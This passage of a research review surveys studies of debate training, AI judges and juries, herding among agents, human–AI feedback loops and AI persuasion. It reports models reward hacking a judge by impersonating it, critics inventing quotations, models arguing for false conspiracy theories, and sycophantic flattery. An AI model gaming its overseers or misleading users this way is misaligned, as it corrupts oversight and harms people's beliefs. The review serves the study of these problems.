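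Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. The debaters came from the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash class of models, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each debate went as follows:

1. Alice, the generator, writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
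3. The frozen judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

One model plays both parts and learns from both. Each player reasons before writing, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees this reasoning. The researchers compared debate with two alternatives, the same setup without Bob and training on the correct answers. They used the correct answers to evaluate debate and the setup without Bob, but not to train the model in either.

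| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. The published analysis gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues warn that this figure is overconfident because the analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and only one run used correct answers.

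The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who has no correct answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so she cannot know when to stop training. A method that keeps accuracy near its peak is therefore more useful to her than one that reaches it only briefly. Kenton and colleagues also measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The correlation declined steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one, which explains the difference in accuracy.

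Without Bob, Alice learned to write passages impersonating the judge or an opponent. She did so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she did not impersonate the judge or her opponent.

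Slower training may explain part of the stability. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter, and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. A model that learns more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The higher peak and the different late behaviour suggest that slower training is not the whole explanation, but a comparison at equal learning rates would be much stronger evidence.

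The judge in this experiment was also only moderately weak and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. Alice began slightly below that level and passed it during training. The result shows that a critic can help a judge that is somewhat behind when the problems have definite answers. Kenton and colleagues caution that results may differ for value judgements and ambiguous tasks, because the judge has no firm fact to help it resist a plausible argument.

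### What the critic learns

Bob can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques kept getting longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this by default. They stopped it by penalising critiques over a word limit, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though Alice's accuracy held up. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

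The default instructions told Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions. He often confirmed them early in training but rarely did later, because his reward depended only on votes against Alice. Once Alice gets three-quarters of the problems right, an honest critic would usually have nothing to report and would earn very little reward. Bob instead learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped, and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority of votes.

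A weaker judge was easier to mislead. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal partly fixed this. The weakened judge's accuracy became steadier, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she had reached under the normal judge, though she also used capital letters and made accusations of her own. With the normal judge, the rebuttal brought no advantage.

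Kenton and colleagues also tried using the correct answers to reward Bob, the critic. Bob learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. So the critic could often tell good solutions from bad ones and still have trouble convincing a weaker judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely.

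Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had a less encouraging result. Training raised the generator's accuracy on mathematics problems, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse as training went on. The model, from the Qwen3 series, could already solve and judge most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models, needed no such limit, and updated all the model's parameters.

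Any of these differences could have mattered, and neither team varied them one at a time. On easy problems most solutions are right, so a critic has fewer real errors to find and may be more likely to invent some. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because the critic dominated in Kenton and colleagues' runs too until they limited how much it could write.

It is also unclear whether the critic has to keep learning. In preliminary tests at DeepMind, a frozen critic worked no better than no critic, which suggests that Bob must improve along with Alice. But Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by picking the best of many attempts, and found that critiques raised accuracy while optimising the critic added little. A fixed critic may have been enough because picking among attempts puts less pressure on the judge than a long training run does.

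Two other remedies failed. One had the judge choose the better of two solutions, which let the model exploit the judge even faster. The other required Alice to write her solution in short numbered steps, which should make it easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

### Which AI judges debate helps

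Debate has a less consistent effect on AI judges when nobody trains the debaters. The experiment on unfamiliar technologies, in which debate improved human accuracy, also gave the arguments to AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports these results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
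|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, did no better than a coin toss after reading the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

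These judges already knew most of the answers, whereas the human judges began below 50% accuracy. The contrast in the paper's title therefore doesn't separate the kind of judge from how much the judge knew. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told the AI judges beforehand to hold a true or a false general belief about each technology, which lowered their accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, while the other three large models hardly changed.

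Among judges instructed to hold a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps the belief may just be following its instructions, whereas a person who keeps a mistaken belief has failed to learn something. The tests without these instructions are more natural, but they leave strong judges little room to improve.

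Differences in the judges' ability may explain some of the variation. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Summarising their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Kenton and colleagues say that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the judge must have something to learn from the critic but also be able to check what it says. Gemma may have been too weak to check the critic's claims, and the best judges may have had little to learn.

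### Juries of AI judges

Developers can have several AI judges vote when one is unreliable, but voting helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how much judges' mistakes overlapped on 419 difficult comparisons between two answers. Each jury was a single model asked several times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary. The correlation between the errors of two votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax family.

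Their method for predicting a jury's accuracy assumes that each question has its own chance of getting a correct vote. When the correlation is high, that chance is close to 0 or 1 for most questions, so the model gets a given question right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. If a single vote is right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results for a majority of five:

| Error correlation | Five votes are right |
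|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% |
| 0.7 | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

Four extra votes add 14 points when errors are independent, but less than one point at the correlations Yang and colleagues measured. On real juries, the formula's typical error was under one point, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

Mixing models from different families did not make their votes independent, and these juries also did worse than independent votes would have. This may be partly because the jurors, who all had the same instructions, read the task in the same way. The judges also shared some simple biases. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better judges, and 32% of those of the smallest Qwen3 model. Developers can remove this bias by showing every pair in both orders, but only because they know to look for it.

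Yang and colleagues also had pairs of models debate their verdicts. The smallest Qwen3 model's decisions improved by about 30 points when it debated a much stronger partner. But they do not credit the gain to the debate, because the program recorded a default answer whenever it failed to read a model's reply and did not track how often that happened. Even if the scores are accurate, the best pair they mention was right 89.7% of the time, slightly below the 90.0% its stronger member scored alone, so the weaker model may simply have deferred to the stronger one.

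Judges of very different designs might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. The two decision models, Jev and Decider, and three language models judged about 5,000 items that human raters had already judged. For example, they judged whether a chemistry answer included a required point or how well a student had written an essay.

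When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For Decider, the rates were 86.5% and 47.9%. More reasoning and more expensive language models did not change the pattern. So neither a judge's confidence nor a second model's agreement protects against shared errors.

Some of these errors may be differences in marking standards. On most of the tasks that used a scale, the language models and Jev gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Whether these are errors or different standards hardly matters for training, because a model rewarded by any of these judges would learn the same departure from human judgement, and checking with a second judge would seldom reveal it.

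### What happens when the judges talk

Jurors who vote separately at least do not add to each other's mistakes. In the technology experiment, AI judges also discussed each debate in panels of three or seven before deciding. The researchers told some members to hold the true general belief and others the false one, so that the majority was right in half of the panels and wrong in the rest.

Panel members mostly moved toward the majority during discussion. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of this loss came from panels that started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

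When these panels of copies did not have to reach consensus, judges who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than judges who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The rates were 26% and 18% in panels of three, and 17% and 9% in panels of seven. Increasing the panel from three copies to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any voting or discussion rule.

Panels of different models did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges were drawn from five models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when they were copies of one model. In the mixed panels, judges who were in the minority and wrong changed their answer 28% of the time, compared with 11% for those who were in the minority and right. This is the best evidence in these experiments that variety among AI judges helps, but the mixed panels also included models that had responded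 better to debate, and the researchers gave each judge in them a different persona, with details such as age and background. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from better judges.

In larger groups, the first few judgements can settle the outcome. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment on how people choose music. One after another, AI agents saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, the agents had no information about each other. In others, they saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in a third kind of group, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

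Each group was a single model playing at least 720 characters with different tastes. For all 13 models, seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from the model's independent choices. By the researchers' measure, the average shift was about nine times as large as among people when only the counts were visible, and four times as large when the list was also sorted by popularity. For every model, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. The groups were also less able than people to recover from a bad start.

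Models designed to reason before answering herded much less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was in order. The comparison with people is rough because they listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. Since there is no right answer about which song is best, the experiment shows that a group of models can lose its independent judgement, but not that it will reach a false conclusion. A sequence of AI reviewers that each see the previous verdicts has the same structure, so the fifth approval might add almost nothing to the first.

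### When another checker is worth adding

Adding an AI checker helps most when it is likely to be right where the existing one is wrong. Suppose a judge misses 10% of the errors in the reports it reads. If a second judge repeats 96% of those misses (the rate for Jev's most confident errors), the two together still miss 9.6% of the errors. A worse second judge that misses 20% of errors, but independently of the first, would reduce that to 2%. It would probably also raise more false alarms, which somebody would have to check.

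Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about safety measures in general. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail together, ten are no better than one. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. They examined seven alignment techniques and tentatively found that many of the techniques' weaknesses overlap.

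Passing uncertain cases to another AI judge has the same limit. Rao and Callison-Burch let a decision model handle the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to a language model. This saved a lot of money, but it never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence cut-off.

Using a critic during training can help even when the critic is a copy of the model it criticises. Bob has the same knowledge as Alice and probably many of the same blind spots, but his reward gives him a reason to look for mistakes that she has a reason to hide. He can catch errors that the model is able to recognise, such as a skipped step or a bluff, but not errors that neither player can see. The critic also helped only when the judge could tell real objections from invented ones, which in the DeepMind experiment required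 a reasonably capable judge and a word limit.

Adding more AI checkers therefore helps only under fairly narrow conditions. Their mistakes have to differ, they should record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and the judge has to be able to check their claims. Developers can control when verdicts are recorded, but to find out whether the mistakes differ, they need a sample of cases whose answers did not come from the checkers.

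## Studies of how AI use changes people's judgement

People who check an AI's work also learn from it, so over time they may start to make similar mistakes. The experiments with human judges measured whether an argument changed a verdict. When people and AI systems correct each other repeatedly, the outcome also depends on what people learn from each exchange, including how it affects their judgement of the next question before they see the AI's answer.

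### From people to a machine and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. The main experiment began with 50 people, who each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy photographs in known proportions, so every set had a right answer, and exactly half the sets were more sad. The participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points.

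The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new sets, again half of them sad, the network answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. A network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

The bias grew because people's answers were noisy. They were right only 63% of the time, so the faces predicted their answers poorly. To test this explanation, the researchers trained two more networks on labels with the same 3-point lean. The network trained on otherwise correct labels kept a 3-point bias, while the one trained on otherwise random labels answered "more sad" every time. The faces couldn't predict a random label, so a network that always gave the more common label was right most often.

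The network trained on people's answers was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people. Based on the published figures, it was right on about 81% of the sad sets and 51% of the happy ones, compared with 66% and 60% for the people. It made slightly fewer random errors than they did, but its bias towards answering "more sad" was much larger. People's own bias shrank with practice, as they answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first quarter of the task and 51.9% after that. The network learned from all the answers equally, so it also picked up the early bias.

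In the third stage, 50 new people first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For 300 more sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 32.7% of the time. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" also rose, from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, so people had learned to judge faces more as the network did.

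A chain made up only of people did not have this effect. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then saw this second group's answers and did not become measurably more biased. Glickman and Sharot also ran two versions in which they misled participants about where the answers came from.

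| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the source disagreed | Rise in "more sad" answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| Network | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| People | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 (not significant) |

People therefore learned more bias when the answers came from the network, and also when they believed the answers came from it. The belief had the larger effect on how often people switched their answers. They switched about a third of the time when they thought they were seeing an AI's answers, even if the answers were another person's.

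This is good evidence for each step in a loop, but the experiment completed the loop only once. Nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers, so it is unclear whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or faded. The main result is also about bias, not accuracy. Someone who always copied the network would have been right slightly more often than the first group, and Glickman and Sharot accept that learning from it could be rational.

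### Learning from an accurate machine

A second experiment compared good and bad advice. In each trial, 120 people watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They did this alone for 30 trials and then for 30 trials with each of three simple programs. One was always correct, another overestimated by an average of 25 points, and the third made random errors that were just as large but in both directions.

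| Condition | Average error, in points | Average bias to the right, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| Accurate program | 13.5 | 1.3 |
| Biased program | 14.7 | 2.7 |
| Noisy program | 14.4 | 1.2 |

Participants gave their own estimates before they saw the program's, so the improvement with the accurate program did not come from copying. In follow-up experiments, 50 people worked with only the accurate program and 50 with only the biased one, for five blocks of trials each. The accurate program reduced errors by an average of 3.6 points and the biased one produced an average bias of 5.0. Both effects grew with practice. People absorbed about 8% of the program's bias in the main experiment and 20% in the follow-up.

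In the main experiment, participants thought the accurate program had influenced them much more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. People who don't realise that a source has changed their judgement have little reason to correct for it.

The accurate program showed the right percentage after every estimate, so the result shows that people improve when they get reliable feedback. It is weaker evidence about the effect of an AI that is usually right but occasionally makes systematic errors, because people might learn those errors too.

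Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. They asked people which of six faces, belonging to men and women of three races, was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants then briefly saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards they chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%, while a control group that saw abstract patterns went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The question has no definite right answer, but people's choices shifted towards pictures that overrepresented white men. Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long any of these effects last.

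### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

Other trials have used AI to correct people. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported two experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model that argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other. Earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs usually had modest effects, especially on committed believers.

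In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out which part of a conversation with an AI changes people's confidence in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model summarised the theory in one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The second had 903 and added a control group that talked about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

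| Experiment | What the AI did or how researchers presented it | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | Original conversation | 10.9 |
| First | Aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Gave replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Researchers called it a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Researchers disclosed that it would try to persuade | 9.1 |
| First | Argued without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
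| Second | Original conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | Sent one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second | Discussed an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing facts and reasoned argument was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. A single message retained an estimated 79% of it, so most of the benefit did not require a back-and-forth conversation. In pooled data from three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief still fell by 10.7 points among those whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

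The experiments could reliably detect only large differences between versions, about 6 or 7 points in the first experiment. They therefore show that no other feature accounted for most of the effect, but tone and length may still have contributed to it. The AI that argued without facts also differed by telling more stories and appealing more to empathy. Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

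*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends this to theories that emerged just after two crises, when there was still little evidence to cite against them. Conversations averaging about seven minutes reduced belief in these theories and suspicions of a cover-up. Some evidence suggests that the change persisted and made people less receptive to later conspiracy theories, but this evidence is partly correlational and weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect.

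These trials show that AI arguments can correct false beliefs that are hard to shift. But the researchers decided in advance that the AI would argue against whatever theory the participant named, and a few conspiracies have been real.

### Whether the AI has to be right

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. This advantage could spread truth or falsehood, depending on whether true claims are easier to argue for.

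Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In most versions, they allowed the AI to lie. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. The last column comes from the same kind of automated fact-check.

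| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory, in points | Fall when it argued against, in points | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

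On average, the models were about as good at raising belief in false theories as at lowering it. GPT-5.2 was the exception among the newer models, usually arguing against the theory even when told to promote it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

Arguing for the truth had one advantage, which was that it changed people's beliefs by a large amount more often. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory shifted their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. Arguments for a theory more often led people to think it might be true.

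Suppose an AI moves people about 12 points towards whichever side it argues for, and argues for the true side in a fraction p of conversations. The average movement towards the truth is then 12p − 12(1 − p), which is 9.6 points if the AI is right 90% of the time and zero if it is right half the time. A person persuaded in this way holds a true belief because the AI argued for it, so her beliefs are reliable only if the AI reliably picks the true side.

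Telling GPT-4o to use accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was told to promote. But even when it argued for the theory as instructed, it was less persuasive than before. With these effect sizes, an AI that took the true side only half the time would still move people 3.2 points towards the truth on average.

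However, an AI can mislead people even when its claims are accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. An AI can select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them, so someone who checked each claim would find little wrong.

People misled by an AI could still change their minds. After an AI had promoted a theory to them, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This is encouraging evidence against lock-in, but the correction came within minutes and from researchers who knew what the first AI had said. Outside an experiment, people may never learn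 that an AI has misled them.

Participants in that experiment also rated the arguments for a theory as stronger than the arguments against one (4.1 and 3.8 out of 5). However, in a pooled result from the same paper, people rated the AI that argued against theories more highly, so the finding about ratings is less certain than the finding about changes in belief.

### Flattery and belief amplification

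Chatbots tend to agree with people in ordinary use, unlike in the trials on conspiracy beliefs, where researchers told the AI to disagree. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues measured this tendency, known as sycophancy, in 11 models. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, including in cases of deception and illegal conduct, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026). People who received flattering replies became less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with someone else, but they preferred and trusted these replies.

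If developers train on users' ratings, that preference will push the next model to agree more. Unlike the sets of faces, a quarrel between friends usually has no recorded right answer, so the ratings would not reveal the mistake. The study provides evidence that models flatter and that people like it. Whether flattery increases from one model to the next depends on how developers use the ratings and whether they train against it.

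Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe how the same process might work within one long conversation. They base their framework on press reports of delusions, violence and suicide linked to chatbot use, and on patients with emerging psychosis or mania whom two of them have seen in British clinics.

Dohnány and colleagues describe a process they call bidirectional belief amplification. In their account, a user voices a suspicion, such as that his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot has learned to validate users because people reward it, so it treats the suspicion as reasonable. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable and impartial source and returns with a stronger version. The chatbot's replies are also based on the earlier messages, which makes further agreement more likely.

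They expect the risk to be greater for people with psychosis, who may form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for isolated people, who have fewer friends to disagree with them. A chatbot that replaces those friends removes a source of correction as well as adding a source of error.

To test the mechanism, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. They varied how paranoid the simulated users were and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the model adapts to paranoid language in ways that could do harm, but two copies of a language model may echo each other much more readily than a person would echo a chatbot.

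The cases can't show how often this happens to real users, or whether chatbots cause it. Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. If one in 10,000 of them developed psychosis each year for unrelated reasons, there would be 70,000 new cases a year, and many of those people would have talked to a chatbot about their fears. Hopkins and colleagues also say that nobody has established a direct causal link in the reported deaths.

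### Looking for a loop in conversation logs

Qiu and colleagues, whose model shows how circulating beliefs can become locked in, also looked for early signs of this in real conversations. They used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They reasoned that if people and models were reinforcing each other's ideas, the ideas in people's messages should become less varied. This should happen faster after each switch to a new version, since developers train new versions on more recent human data.

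First, they had a language model extract the concepts in each conversation, such as "environmental protection", and arranged more than five million of these in a tree. Similar concepts sit close together on small branches, which join into larger ones. For most of their tests they kept only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The main measure, lineage diversity, uses pairs of concepts drawn at random from people's messages. For each pair, let b be the number of concepts on the smallest branch that contains both, and let T be the number in the whole tree. Then

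diversity = 1 − log(average of T/b) / log T.

In a tree of 10,000 concepts, diversity is 1 if the smallest branch containing each pair is the whole tree. If the smallest branch containing each pair has 100 concepts, T/b is 100 and diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0.

The formula gives great weight to exact repeats. If 1% of the pairs in this tree were the same concept and all the others were completely unrelated, the average of T/b would be about 101, and diversity would again be about 0.5. A burst of messages about one election could therefore lower the score sharply. Two users who took opposite sides on abortion would count as mentioning the same concept, so the measure reflects what people discuss more than what they believe.

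On the main measure, diversity fell over the year in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that diversity may rise when people find more uses for a model, and that users may have divided their tasks between the cheaper and the more capable model, although they doubt this explains the difference on moral and political topics.

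The evidence about new versions was more consistent. The data covered three switches, and after each one the trend on the main measure turned significantly downwards. The other measures fit this pattern less well after the third switch, and one turned upwards, though not significantly. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, to check whether the change came simply from different people using the site. Among these users, all six measures suggested less diversity after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

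An abrupt change at a switch to a new version is better evidence than a gradual decline, because most other influences change smoothly. But the new version may, for example, refuse some requests or handle others better, and either could change what people ask about without changing their opinions. News events can also happen near a switch, and with only three switches, coincidences are hard to rule out.

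For there to be a loop, people's earlier conversations would have to shape the new model's answers, and those answers would then have to narrow people's ideas. A reaction to new versions would not be enough. The logs do not record the training or what users believed before they typed. Qiu and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they do not know why diversity dropped.

### Combining trials, cases and logs

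Because the trials assigned people at random, they can show that an AI's behaviour caused a change in judgement. The face and dot experiments could also show whether the change was a mistake, because the researchers knew the right answers. But these studies used short, artificial tasks and mostly measured the effect straight away, so they show what an AI can do to people's judgement under set conditions but don't show how often this happens in daily life.

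Case reports can reveal harms that no trial was designed to find, including ones that would be unethical to cause on purpose. They help researchers decide what to study, but they don't include the users who had similar conversations and came to no harm. Logs cover far more people over much longer periods and show what people actually ask, but they rarely show whether anyone ended up with a true belief.

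Even a long randomized trial can leave cause and effect unclear when participants choose how much to use the AI. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used a text chatbot or one of two voice versions. Those who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had. But the researchers assigned the version and let people decide how long to use it, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more.

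Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that randomly alters the chatbot replies volunteers receive in everyday use. This would combine the realism of logs with the randomization of a trial. To measure accuracy as well as diversity, researchers could occasionally ask the volunteers questions whose answers can be checked.

### Groups that contain both people and AI

Glickman and Sharot's chain is a very simple mixed network, with one machine between two groups of people. Larger networks are harder to predict from experiments on people or AI alone. Hashemi and colleagues compared AI-only groups choosing songs with an earlier experiment on people, and the AI agents herded much more. Among people, the first 30 participants' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did only when the most popular songs were listed first. For 12 of the 13 models, early choices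 were the better predictor even when the songs were listed in random order.

If the people in a mixed group kept this independence, they might correct the models' early mistakes. But they might also defer to the models, as Glickman and Sharot's participants deferred to anything they thought was an AI. Which happened would probably depend on who chose first and on whether members were labelled as human or AI. It could also change from one generation of models to the next, since more capable models herded less.

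What people post also matters, because others read it and later models may learn from it. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to an AI, and to say how likely they were to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory changed what people would post much less. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 had raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share who would publish a supporting post rose by fewer than 9 points with each model, and neither rise was statistically significant.

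People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, since sharing false claims can damage their reputation. If they behaved this way outside the experiment, fewer of the falsehoods an AI taught them would get back into its training data through public posts. But nobody published the posts in the experiment, and this caution doesn't keep falsehoods out of private conversations with a chatbot, which developers may also use for training.

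## Observations of human-AI work in mathematics, software and research

In experiments, researchers usually know the right answers, but teams working on real problems usually don't. How well people and AI systems correct each other on those problems therefore depends on what else can expose a mistake. A mathematician can have a computer check a proof line by line. A programmer can run tests, though these cover only the cases that someone thought of. Someone deciding whether a new AI system is safe may have no decisive test until people are already using it.

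### What a formal proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, which are strict enough for a computer to verify every step. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists, but AI systems can now do much of it. Researchers call this automated translation autoformalisation.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic rules, as long as the code contains no placeholders for missing steps and no extra assumptions. Nobody has to understand the proof or trust the AI that wrote it. Lean is therefore close to the error-free checker that Amin and colleagues' theorem on poor outside answers assumes.

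People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. The statement "a − b is never negative" is then easy to prove, but anyone who had ordinary subtraction in mind would be wrong to rely on it. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the mistake, because the proof is correct.

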